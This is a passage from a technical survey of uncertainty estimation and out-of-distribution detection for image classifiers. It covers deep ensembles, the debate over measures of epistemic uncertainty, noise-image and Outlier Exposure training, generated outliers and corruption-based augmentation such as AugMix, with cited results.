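Some networks output a number instead of a class, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead. In the recipe of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, each member then outputs two values: a mean μ, which is its estimate, and a variance σ², which expresses how noisy it expects the true value to be. Apart from a constant, the training loss for a true distance y is

½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

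If the estimate is wrong by 4 metres, the loss is 8.0 when σ is 1 metre, 1.9 when σ is 4 metres and 2.8 when σ is 16 metres. Training therefore moves σ towards the size of the typical error.

The ensemble's prediction is an equal mixture of the members' distributions. The variance of a mixture is its average squared value minus the square of its mean μ̄:

(1/M) Σₘ (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ̄² = (1/M) Σₘ σₘ² + (1/M) Σₘ (μₘ − μ̄)²

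The first term on the right is the average predicted variance, usually read as aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the variance of the means, which measures disagreement. Here is an invented example in which every member predicts a σ of 2 metres:

| Scene | Members' estimates (m) | Average predicted variance | Variance of the means | Total variance | Standard deviation (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
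| Clear | 38, 39, 40, 41, 42 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Foggy | 25, 30, 40, 50, 55 | 4 | 130 | 134 | 11.6 |

The ensemble's estimate is 40 metres in both scenes, and no member's predicted uncertainty is higher in fog, so only the variance of the members' means distinguishes the two scenes.

The variance of the means leaves out the noise, so it is not enough on its own. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed this with 20 noisy points from a cubic curve. Five networks that predicted only a mean gave worse uncertainty estimates than networks that also learned a variance. However, Gillis and Trappenberg point out that a high predicted variance reduces a point's influence on training, so the network may keep fitting that point badly. Some of what the model has failed to learn can then appear as noise.

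### The dispute over epistemic uncertainty

In the usual interpretation, average member entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that fixing a model removes doubt about which model is right, so any remaining entropy must come from ambiguity in the data. Since the right model is unknown, one averages this entropy over the plausible models. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) calls mutual information a "fundamentally Bayesian object" because it treats the model's parameters as random. For an ensemble, the interpretation therefore depends on whether a few trained networks can represent all the models that are plausible given the data.

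Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that mutual information is the wrong measure of epistemic uncertainty, even for an ideal ensemble with unlimited members. They use base-2 logarithms, so its maximum for two classes is 1. If the members' probabilities for "truck" are spread evenly from 0 to 1, they treat this as complete ignorance and expect maximum epistemic uncertainty, but mutual information is only 0.28 and average member entropy is 0.72. Mutual information reaches 1 when half the members are certain of "truck" and half are certain of "car". They conclude that it measures conflict rather than ignorance. It also depends on where the probabilities lie, since an even spread from 0.3 to 0.7 gives 0.04, while an equally wide spread from 0.6 to 1 gives 0.07.

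Wimmer and colleagues also claim, mistakenly, that mutual information can fail to rise when the members' probabilities spread further apart around the same mean, and *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats the claim. Such a spread leaves predictive entropy unchanged, because the mean is the same, but lowers average member entropy, because entropy is concave. Mutual information is the difference between the two, so it must rise. The example from Wimmer and colleagues does not support their claim because it compares distributions with different means.

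Their objection to adding epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to get the total is stronger. Before any training, an ideal measure would put both total and epistemic uncertainty at their maximum. If both are measured on the same scale, aleatoric uncertainty must then be zero, even when the images are ambiguous. Average member entropy is only the members' current estimate of that ambiguity, and it changes as they learn. Wimmer and colleagues trained ensembles of ten networks on CIFAR-10 and found that this average fell as the training set grew from 1% of the images to all of them, although the images were no less ambiguous.

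The split also depends on the method. In another test, networks trained on rectangles were shown irregular polygons. Both parts rose with a deep ensemble, but with a Laplace approximation, which samples variations around one trained network's weights, almost all of the increase was in mutual information.

Another criticism concerns the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more data would remove. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) shows that mutual information is only an estimate of that reduction and can be far from the true value. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the measure and the definition can contradict each other. The proof uses an abstract example, which can be illustrated with a new kind of truck. Its rear lights are either red or amber, with equal probability, and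 all the training photographs show it by day with its lights off. The mutual information between the unknown fact and the colour engineers want to predict stays at 0.693 however many daytime photographs they add, but one photograph taken at night reduces it to zero.

Young divides uncertainty into three kinds: aleatoric uncertainty, which no amount of data would remove, uncertainty that more data of the same sort would remove, and uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would remove. The distinction matters when deciding what data to collect, because a high disagreement score on foggy images is not a reason to collect more clear-day photographs.

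Young also argues that ensemble disagreement is a poor estimate of the ideal mutual information. In a noisy version of the example, the correct value was 0.368, but the mutual information computed from eight small networks fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, because all eight learned the same hedged answer. An ordinary deep ensemble differs in that its loss does not cover the unfamiliar case.

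Young's second experiment, which is closer to that position, used linear models with 60 weights and only 20 training examples. Away from the training data, the variance of their predictions was proportional to the square of the scale of the initial random weights, so doubling that scale would quadruple the variance with no change in the data. Vision networks are not linear, but the result is a good reason not to compare raw scores between ensembles with different training settings.

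Defenders of these measures have responded in two ways, one of which is to change the formula. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) uses variance for each class separately. For image B and the class "truck", the total of 0.240 splits into 0.010 within the members and 0.230 between them. Variance doesn't change when the members' probabilities all shift by the same amount, which resolves the complaint about location. The complaint about ignorance remains, because probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 have a variance of 0.083, less than the 0.25 for an even split between 0 and 1.

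*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) stays closer to mutual information by dividing each class's variance by twice that class's average probability and adding up the results. The sum approximates mutual information when disagreement is small, and the individual terms show which classes the members disagree about. However, this score has the same problems with ignorance and location.

The other answer is that the right measure depends on the purpose. In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) derive the measures from the loss chosen to judge predictions. Log loss leads to mutual information and squared loss leads to variance, so the two are not competing definitions of one quantity. Whether disagreement counts as epistemic uncertainty depends on what engineers deploy. If they pick one of the five networks at random, disagreement is uncertainty about which network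 they will get. If they deploy the average of all five, there is no such choice, and the same quantity is part of the averaged prediction's entropy.

Their formula also has a third term, the gap between the averaged prediction and the truth. If image C is really a car, this gap is (0.99 − 0)² = 0.98 under squared loss, while disagreement is zero. Calculating the gap requires knowing the right answer. Alamri and colleagues explain why several measures can coexist, but mutual information still measures exactly the disagreement between members, which does not always isolate epistemic uncertainty.

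### Choosing a score

Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend starting from the decision at hand and the cost of getting it wrong. The scores above suit different questions:

| Question | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| How uncertain is the ensemble's answer, whatever the cause? | Predictive entropy |
| Do the members disagree, leaving aside doubt that they share? | Mutual information or summed variance |
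| Which classes do they disagree about? | Variance for each class |
| How often do the members' final labels differ? | Vote disagreement |
| How far off might a distance estimate be? | Total variance of the mixture |
| Do the members disagree about the distance? | Variance of the means |

Predictive entropy is often the natural choice for deciding whether to trust an answer, because an ambiguous image can cause an error as easily as an unfamiliar one. It can waste effort when used to choose which images to label next. Gillis and Trappenberg note that it selects images too ambiguous for a label to help, and mutual information avoids many of these. Mutual information has the clearer rationale for detecting shift, but which score works best has to be settled by experiment. Vote disagreement discards the most information, but it works even when the members output only labels.

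## Training on noise images to give an uncertain answer

Ensemble disagreement depends on members happening to differ on unfamiliar images, which their training does not require. Noise-image training is more direct because its loss penalizes confident answers on artificial images that show no known class. It needs only one network, and the warning score can be as simple as the maximum softmax probability.

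### Why confidence grows far from the data

Part of the motivation is a theorem from Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. It concerns networks built from ReLUs, units that leave positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones. As long as the same units stay at zero, the whole network only multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers and adds constants. The space of possible inputs therefore splits into a finite number of regions, and within each region the logit of class k is

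fₖ(x) = vₖ · x + aₖ

Here vₖ holds one weight per pixel value and aₖ is a constant. Both change from region to region.

Now multiply an image x by a growing factor α. The scaled images lie along a straight ray. Each region is convex, so a ray that leaves it cannot re-enter it, and since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one of them. From then on

fₖ(αx) = α(vₖ · x) + aₖ

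and the gap between any two logits grows in proportion to α. The softmax turns an ever-growing gap into a probability that approaches 1. Suppose the final region gives logits of 0.3α for car, 0.2α for truck and 0.1α for cyclist:

| α | Probability of "car" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.993 |
| 100 | 0.99995 |

The only exception is a tie, where two classes share the largest value of vₖ · x. Ties occur for almost no x unless two classes have identical weights in that region. Hein and colleagues consider identical weights hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a standard way to improve calibration, does not help because a larger α cancels the division.

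The theorem applies to each member of an ensemble separately. If the members become certain of different classes, their disagreement can still serve as a warning, but they may all become certain of the same class.

In a radial basis function network, by contrast, each logit is a sum of terms that shrink with distance from the training points. Every logit approaches zero far from all those points, so the predicted class probabilities become nearly equal.

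The theorem doesn't directly cover images, because pixel values have limits. If they run from 0 to 1, doubling the values in an image that contains a white pixel gives an invalid image. Hein and colleagues tested how well these limits prevent overconfidence. They multiplied each random noise image by the smallest factor at which a CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence, and the median factor was 8.1. They then brought the pixel values back into the valid range. On 99.9% of the resulting images, the network still gave one class a probability above 0.95. Overconfidence far from the data is therefore a practical problem for images too.

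### Noise added to training examples

An early way to teach uncertainty came from Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*. Their method takes each training input x, adds random Gaussian noise to get a perturbed input x̃, and asks for a wide range of possible answers there. The loss is

loss = −ln p(y | x) + γ KL(wide distribution ‖ network's output for x̃)

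The first term rewards accurate answers on the real data. The second measures how far the output for the noisy input is from a chosen wide distribution, and γ sets the weight of this second term.

In a network that estimates distance, for example, the wide distribution could be a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 metres. If the network gives the right distance for a noisy input but a standard deviation of 2 metres, the KL divergence is 10.4, and it would be zero if the standard deviation were 10 metres. Hafner and colleagues centre the wide distribution on the true answer, so the network learns to be less certain about noisy inputs while still giving its best estimate.

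Hafner and colleagues tested this on regression, where the answer is a number, and not on images. They first used a noisy sine curve with training points in only two bands. An ordinary network and a standard Bayesian one, which learns a distribution over some of its weights, were both overconfident outside the bands, and the new loss prevented this. The second task was to predict flight delays from eight facts about each flight. When the networks started with ten labelled flights and chose ten more at a time, those trained with noise had lower log loss on the test flights. With all 700,000 training flights, the Bayesian network had a log loss of 4.38 with or without the method. Hafner and colleagues left image classification to future work and suggested that it might need correlated noise, in which neighbouring pixels vary together.

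### CEDA and ACET

Hein and colleagues did train on noise images. Their first method is confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA). It creates the noise in three steps:

1. Half of the noise images are training images with their pixels shuffled, and half have random pixel values.
2. A Gaussian blur smooths each one, so that it has larger patches of similar brightness, as photographs do.
3. The program stretches the contrast to fill the full range from 0 to 1.

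Each training batch is half real images and half noise. With z for a noise image, the loss is

loss = −ln p_y(x) + λ maxₖ ln pₖ(z)

with λ = 1. The first term is the usual log loss. The second is the logarithm of the top probability on the noise image. With ten classes it is close to 0 when the network is certain and falls to −2.30 when every class gets 0.1, so lowering the loss pushes the network towards an even split.

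CEDA applies the penalty only at the noise images it happens to draw, and the network may still be confident about very similar ones. Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) therefore searches around each noise image for a version with high confidence and applies the penalty there:

loss = −ln p_y(x) + λ max over u near z of [maxₖ ln pₖ(u)]

"Near" means no pixel value differs by more than 0.3. The search takes 40 steps, each changing the pixel values by 0.0075 in the direction that raises the network's confidence. It finds an approximate worst case, because checking every possible image is impossible.

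The table gives the AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 test images from several kinds of OOD input, using the top probability as the score. For "adversarial noise", Hein and colleagues altered noise in the same way to raise confidence, but with a 200-step search.

| OOD input | Plain training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.827 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Adversarial noise | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.999 |
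| SVHN house numbers | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.852 |

Both methods separated the training noise perfectly, and neither increased the error on CIFAR-10, which was 8.87% for both plain training and CEDA and 8.44% for ACET. But CEDA was no better than plain training on adversarial noise. An AUROC of 0.032 means that the network was nearly always more confident about this noise than about real CIFAR-10 images.

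ACET lowered the average top probability on house numbers from 0.800 with plain training to 0.263, although neither method trained on those images. On CIFAR-100 it was 0.764 with both methods. Results for classroom photographs and for ImageNet pictures of other classes also barely changed. A network can recognise blurred noise by its lack of edges and objects, but a photograph of a pickup truck has both. Success on noise, even worst-case noise, is therefore poor evidence that a network will detect unfamiliar objects in ordinary photographs.

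The results also depend on the training data. When Hein and colleagues trained on house numbers instead, ACET improved detection of all four sets of natural images they tried, for example from 0.938 to 0.973 on CIFAR-10. Noise training worked best when the unknown images differed from the known ones in basic visual structure.

ACET also raised the median scaling factor for CIFAR-10 from 8.1 to 45.3. After the pixel values were returned to the valid range, 3.4% of the images got a probability above 0.95, down from 99.9% without ACET. For house numbers, the figure was 50.2%. The theorem still holds for these networks, so training can delay overconfidence but not remove it.

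### Real images as outliers

Training on noise requires no guess about what unknown objects will look like. Hendrycks and colleagues first tried adding noise to the training images and using the results as outliers, but the classifier quickly memorized the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new OOD images. Their method, Outlier Exposure, instead trains the network to be uncertain on real photographs of objects outside its training classes.

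A noisy photograph of a truck still shows a truck, so the noise is the only thing that separates it from the original. A network that lowers its confidence whenever it finds grain will satisfy the loss without learning anything about unknown objects. It also learns the wrong response to a corrupted input. (Training on corrupted images that keep their labels avoids this second problem.)

For a classifier with K classes, the Outlier Exposure loss is

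loss = −ln p_y(x) − (λ/K) Σₖ ln pₖ(x′)

where x′ is an outlier image and λ is 0.5 for images. The second term is the cross-entropy between an even split and the network's output. With three classes and before multiplying by λ, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 cost 3.08, and an even split costs 1.10, the minimum. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 still cost 2.00. CEDA's penalty depends only on the top class, while this one also rises when the network rules any class out.

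Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned already trained networks with this loss for ten passes through the training data. For CIFAR-10, they drew the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. Across eight OOD test sets, the average FPR95 fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. Three of these sets contain artificial noise or shapes. On the other five, which contain photographs, the average fell from 40.3% to 14.9%.

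Averages hide how much the gain depends on the pairing:

| Known images | OOD test images | FPR95 before | FPR95 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 14.4% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 28.8% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 scenes | 47.5% | 17.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 43.5% | 28.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 64.9% | 62.1% |
| Places365 | Other kinds of scene | 87.3% | 87.5% |

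Training on real outliers helped on CIFAR-100, where training on noise images had not. But it barely helped a CIFAR-100 network tested on CIFAR-10, or a scene classifier tested on 69 kinds of scene it had not been trained on.

A common objection is that the training outliers may resemble the test images, which would make the test unfairly easy. The CIFAR images also appear in 80 Million Tiny Images, so Hendrycks and colleagues removed those exact images from the outliers, but other web pictures of the same kinds of object could remain. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), which works with sensor-style data rather than images, treats drawing training outliers from the evaluation datasets as unfair. Its rule is to train with outliers very unlike the known data when the test outliers are similar to that data, and vice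 versa.

Resemblance between the training outliers and the test images cannot explain all of the gain. A house-number classifier trained with photographs of natural scenes as outliers got much better at detecting icons and emojis, with FPR95 falling from 11.4% to 0.3%. And the CIFAR-100 network hardly improved at detecting CIFAR-10 images, although its outliers came from the same web collection as those images. The objection is stronger for Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, where FPR95 on ImageNet's other classes fell from 67.3% to 11.6%. The outliers did not include those classes, but they came from a larger version of ImageNet.

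The variety of outlier images mattered more than their number. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with some of CIFAR-100's classes as outliers and measured the area under the precision–recall curve, a score that accounts for how rare OOD images are. The score was 78.5% with 10 outlier classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50. Using only 50,000 of the web pictures made almost no difference.

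Even a varied collection of outlier images may contain few that are close to the known classes. Zhu, Yu and colleagues therefore alter some of the outliers during training (*Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*, 2023). They change the pixels step by step to increase the outlier loss, as ACET does, but start from a photograph instead of noise. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this gave a lower average FPR95 than the methods they compared it with.

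### Does uncertainty spread outward?

No set of outliers can cover every possible image, but Hafner and colleagues hypothesized that a network only needs to be taught uncertainty near the boundary of the training data, because the effect will spread to everything beyond it. If so, a modest number of outliers near that boundary would be enough.

They cited *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017), which includes a test with points on a plane. When the training outliers were scattered over a square from −50 to 50 in each direction, the classifier was still overconfident close to the known data. When it was trained with 100 outliers from a smaller square, from −20 to 20, it was confident only on the known data and uncertain across the rest of the large square.

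*Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) reports the opposite result with a similar network. The known data formed two clusters centred 20 units apart, and the training outliers lay close around them. When tested on the whole large square, the classifier was highly confident about many points far from both clusters. Changing the number of units in the network or the input dimensions did not alter this. The two results may differ because outliers spread over the smaller square cover a much larger area than outliers that closely follow the boundary.

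The proof of the ReLU theorem suggests why the effect need not spread. For confidence to stay low along a ray, at least two classes must tie for the steepest rise in their logits, and a loss applied only near the data has no term that enforces such ties far away. This argument is not a proof for images, because their pixel values are bounded, but CEDA provides direct evidence that low confidence can fail to spread even to nearby images. Training with CEDA lowered the average top probability on noise images to 0.100, the minimum for ten classes. Adversarially changing each pixel value of such images by at most 0.3 raised the average to 0.985.

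Hafner and colleagues saw uncertainty spread in their sine-curve task, but the input was a single number. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so it can move away from the data in far more directions. The hypothesis can hold in simple cases, but the evidence does not support relying on it for ReLU image classifiers.

Vernekar and colleagues suggest giving the classifier an extra "reject" class for outliers instead of training it to give an even split. Confidence still approaches 1 far from the data, but it may do so for the reject class, which is the right answer there. The reject class helped in the two-dimensional test, although Hein and colleagues had argued that it would not, and Vernekar and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that it helps in general. Both methods worked when the training outliers covered the whole square. With real photographs as outliers, Hendrycks and colleagues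 found a reject class less effective than an even split. The advantage of a reject class therefore seems specific to outliers that lie close around the data.

### Generated outliers

The 2017 paper used a generative adversarial network (GAN) to make outliers near the known data. In a GAN, a generator produces images and a second network tries to distinguish them from real ones. An extra term in the generator's loss rewards images on which the classifier's output is close to an even split across the classes. The classifier trains at the same time to give an even split on the generator's images.

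*Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples* (2018) reverses the generator's goal. It trains the generator to produce images that are unlike the training data but that the classifier still answers confidently, and then trains the classifier to be uncertain about them. This resembles ACET's search for worst-case images, except that a trained generator produces them.

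GANs covered the boundary poorly. In the two-dimensional test of Vernekar and colleagues, the generated points lay close to the data but left parts of its edge empty. Another generator, described in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019), produced a closed ring of points around the data, also in a simple example. On CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.881 without outliers, 0.896 with GAN outliers and 0.972 after adding real ones.

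Later methods build outliers from features, the values that a network computes for an image just before its last layer. VOS (virtual outlier synthesis) fits a Gaussian to each class's features and samples outliers from the Gaussian's low-probability edges. NPOS also picks unlikely features but doesn't assume that features follow a Gaussian. DreamOOD turns unlikely features into pictures with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step.

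These methods often replace softmax probabilities with the energy score, −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ), which is higher for less familiar inputs. Adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy but not the softmax probabilities. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 give an energy of −4.17, while −6, −8 and −9 give the same probabilities but an energy of 5.83. VOS trains a small extra network to separate known images from outliers by their energy.

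An unlikely feature need not lie near a boundary between classes. Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, look for that boundary explicitly:

1. They train an image encoder whose features match the text inputs of the diffusion model Stable Diffusion.
2. They push each training feature in small steps in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, and count the steps until the predicted class changes.
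3. They keep the 5% of features that needed the fewest steps, and push these two steps beyond the boundary.
4. Stable Diffusion turns the results into 1,000 images per class, which serve as outliers in training.

They compared several methods by average AUROC, training on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes:

| Method | Outliers | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
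| Maximum softmax probability | None | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| GAN | Generated images | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| VOS | Unlikely features, Gaussian | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| NPOS | Unlikely features, no Gaussian | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| DreamOOD | Images from unlikely features | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| BOOD | Images from just past a class boundary | 0.97 | 0.92 |

Compared with DreamOOD, BOOD lowered the average FPR95 from 40.3% to 10.7% on CIFAR-100, but only from 38.8% to 35.4% on ImageNet-100. (The paper does not make clear which class counts as positive, so these figures may not be comparable with those for Outlier Exposure.) ReAct, which needs no outliers and limits unusually large activations, also reached an AUROC of 0.92 on ImageNet-100. The large gain on CIFAR-100 is therefore a poor guide to results on larger and more varied images.

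The results depend heavily on where the outliers lie. When Liao and colleagues generated images from the selected features without pushing them over the boundary, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell to 0.078, far worse than guessing. Those images presumably still showed known classes, so the network learned to treat ordinary images as outliers. Pushing randomly chosen features over the boundary gave 0.898. The procedure took about 17 hours, nearly half of which went to generating images. Liao and colleagues also warn that it may work less well on images unlike those Stable Diffusion was trained on, which could be a problem for specialised data such as medical scans.

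Although BOOD's outliers lie close to the known classes, most of its test images do not. The comparison tests the CIFAR-100 network on house numbers, scenes and textures, but not on CIFAR-10. In *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) argue that such tests miss the more important problem of recognising unknown members of a familiar group, such as new breeds of animal.

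Their method works with features alone and generates no pictures. It finds directions v in which the features of normal images vary little, and moves away from the centre μ of the features:

outlier = μ + αv

It sets α so that the outlier is stranger than 95% of a held-out set of normal images but no stranger than the strangest 1%. With a smaller α, no classifier could separate the outliers from normal images, and with a larger one, they would be too easy to separate to be useful. Karzanov and Detyniecki report better detection than earlier methods on OOD images from the same domain as the training data, where noise training had failed.

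Sun and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Empirical Support*, add that being unlikely is not enough to make an outlier useful. A feature may be rare because it lies at an informative boundary, but also because it has drifted towards another known class or corresponds to no meaningful image. They score each candidate z by its distance d from the n training features zᵢ:

E(z) = −ε ln[(1/n) Σᵢ exp(−d(z, zᵢ)/ε)]

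The score is high when z is far from all the training features, and ε controls how quickly the influence of a training feature fades with distance. Sun and Liu start from the highest-scoring training features, add random noise, and reject any candidate that is no longer similar enough to its original class. They then turn the remaining candidate with the highest score into an image. An outlier that starts from a truck should therefore remain truck-like without being a normal truck.

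Other methods edit real photographs, which keeps the setting realistic. In *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked a language model that accepts images to list everything in a picture except its main object. For a panda, the list might include bamboo and a railing. A diffusion model then gradually replaced the main object with the listed items, guided by the energy score of a separate classifier. Li and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a large model trained on images and their captions, on the edited images. On ImageNet, this raised AUROC by 2.80 percentage points and lowered FPR95 by 11.13 points compared with existing methods.

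*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) uses image editing to create training examples for driving. ChatGPT lists objects that would be unusual in a street, such as animals and household items, and Stable Diffusion paints them onto the road or over known objects. This gives a detector examples of unknown objects in street scenes, but only of the kinds that a person or model has listed.

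Generated images can also make tests harder. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, 2022) used a GAN to produce images that look like the training data but cause high mutual information in an ensemble, meaning that its members disagree. Deep ensembles detected these images less well than the usual OOD test sets, even though the GAN had been trained to favour images with high disagreement.

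## Training on corrupted images that keep their labels

Noise-image training uses images that show no known class and penalizes confident answers on them. Training with label-preserving corruption uses degraded photographs of known objects and requires the right answer. A program takes a photograph of a truck, blurs it or adds noise, and keeps "truck" as the target. If c(x) is the corrupted version of image x and y is its label, the loss is

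loss = −ln p_y(c(x))

Under CEDA or Outlier Exposure, the best possible output on an outlier is an equal probability for each class. When a corrupted truck image keeps its label, that output gives a loss of 1.10 with three classes, while a probability of 0.9 for "truck" gives a loss of only 0.11. The network therefore learns to classify corrupted images correctly, and any effect on its ability to warn of distribution shift is a by-product.

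### Three ways to corrupt a training image

The simplest method adds Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel value by an independent random amount. *VITA* (2022) cites earlier work in which this was a strong baseline against common corruptions. However, *Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles* (Yeo, Kar and colleagues, 2021) notes that training with this noise improves performance on other kinds of noise but hurts it on fog and altered contrast.

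Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, use a more varied set of changes. For each training image, their program

1. draws three chains of one to three random operations, such as rotating the image, shifting it or reducing its number of colour levels;
2. applies each chain to a copy of the image and blends the three results with random weights;
3. blends the result with the original image, again with a random weight.

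A long chain of operations can make a picture unrecognizable, but blending keeps it close to the original. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues left out blurring, noise and all other operations that overlap with the benchmark's corruptions.

The full method also has a consistency term. The network processes the original image and two different AugMix versions of it, which gives three sets of probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ with average p̄. The loss is

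loss = −ln p_y(x) + λ × (1/3) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ‖p̄)

The label appears only in the first term, which uses the original image. The second term, the consistency term, pulls the outputs for the altered versions towards the output for the original. It has the same formula as the mutual information of a three-member ensemble, but it compares three versions of one image instead of three networks. On one CIFAR-10 network, mixing alone cut the error on corrupted images from 26.9% to 13.1%, and adding the consistency term cut it to 11.2%.

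Adversarial perturbation changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and keeps the label. (ACET uses a similar search, but starts from noise and asks for uncertainty.) Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues compared it with AugMix and with Mixup, which blends two training images and their labels. A picture that is 70% truck and 30% car then has a target of 0.7 for "truck" and 0.3 for "car", so Mixup does not preserve labels. The table gives averages over four network designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C:

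| Training | Error, clean | Error, corrupted | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.4% | 29.0% | 5.7% | 23.0% |
| Mixup | 5.2% | 23.5% | 13.9% | 11.4% |
| Adversarial | 17.3% | 27.2% | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| AugMix | 5.1% | 12.5% | 3.6% | 8.5% |

The calibration error here is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. AugMix more than halved this error on corrupted images without raising it on clean ones. Adversarial training tripled the error on clean images and barely reduced it on corrupted ones, although it made the network less overconfident on the corrupted images.

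### Corruptions unlike the training ones

AugMix includes no blur operation, but blending a picture with sideways-shifted copies of itself produces something that looks like motion blur. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, suspected that such resemblances between training augmentations and test corruptions explain much of the gain on standard benchmarks. They trained a network with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine basic operations. For each combination, they used the features of a separate network to measure the distance between a given test corruption and the nearest augmented sample. On 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, this distance had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the test error.

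They used the nearest sample instead of the average because a network needs only a few relevant examples. When they trained a network on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (extreme values at scattered pixels), its error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained that noise.

Mintun and colleagues then built a second benchmark from ten corruptions chosen to look unlike the standard ones. They matched its difficulty for a network with ordinary training:

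| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C | Error on the new corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.0% | 27.1% |
| AugMix, without the consistency term | 11.1% | 16.0% |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0% | 23.8% |

Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to a square patch of the image. On ImageNet, its advantage over standard training was 8.8 percentage points on the old corruptions but only 1.1 on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, it raised the error from 42.9% to 59.5% on images with chromatic aberration, a lens fault that leaves coloured fringes around objects. In *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024), training with a wavy distortion also made a network 3.5% less robust than standard training did.

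AugMix kept most of its advantage, so its benefit extends beyond the corruptions in the benchmark. But an engineer who trains with AugMix and tests on CIFAR-10-C will still overestimate how well the network handles unfamiliar corruptions.

### Does the warning weaken?

If a network learns to ignore a corruption, its outputs may no longer show that the corruption is present. If AugMix's consistency term reached zero for some corruption, the network would output the same probabilities for a corrupted image of a truck as for the clean one, so any score computed from those probabilities would also be the same. Ensemble disagreement would also be the same for both images if every member learned to ignore the corruption.

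Whether this is a fault depends on what the alarm is for. Suppose a network gets 30 of 100 foggy images wrong, and corruption training reduces the errors to 12 and makes the network as confident on the other 88 as it is on clear days. An alarm that uses low confidence to detect fog will then miss most of the foggy images, but an alarm for wrong answers needs to flag only the 12. It fails only if the network has become just as confident about those.

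The calibration results suggest that confidence does not generally exceed accuracy. In the AugMix comparison, calibration error on corrupted images fell along with classification error. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues also tested an ensemble of AugMix networks on ImageNet-C. The ensemble made more mistakes as the corruptions became more severe, but its calibration error stayed nearly constant, so its confidence must have fallen roughly as much as its accuracy. However, calibration is an average over groups of images, so good calibration does not guarantee that the remaining mistakes get lower confidence than the correct answers.

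For OOD inputs the concern is different, because a network that has become more tolerant of odd images may accept a moose as a truck. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *PixMix*, measured corruption error and OOD detection for the same networks:

| Training | CIFAR-10: corruption error | CIFAR-10: OOD AUROC | CIFAR-100: corruption error | CIFAR-100: OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.4% | 0.919 | 50.0% | 0.777 |
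| Mixup | 21.0% | 0.882 | 48.0% | 0.717 |
| AugMix, without the consistency term | 12.4% | 0.892 | 35.4% | 0.849 |
| Outlier Exposure | 25.1% | 0.984 | 51.5% | 0.903 |
| PixMix | 9.5% | 0.970 | 30.5% | 0.893 |

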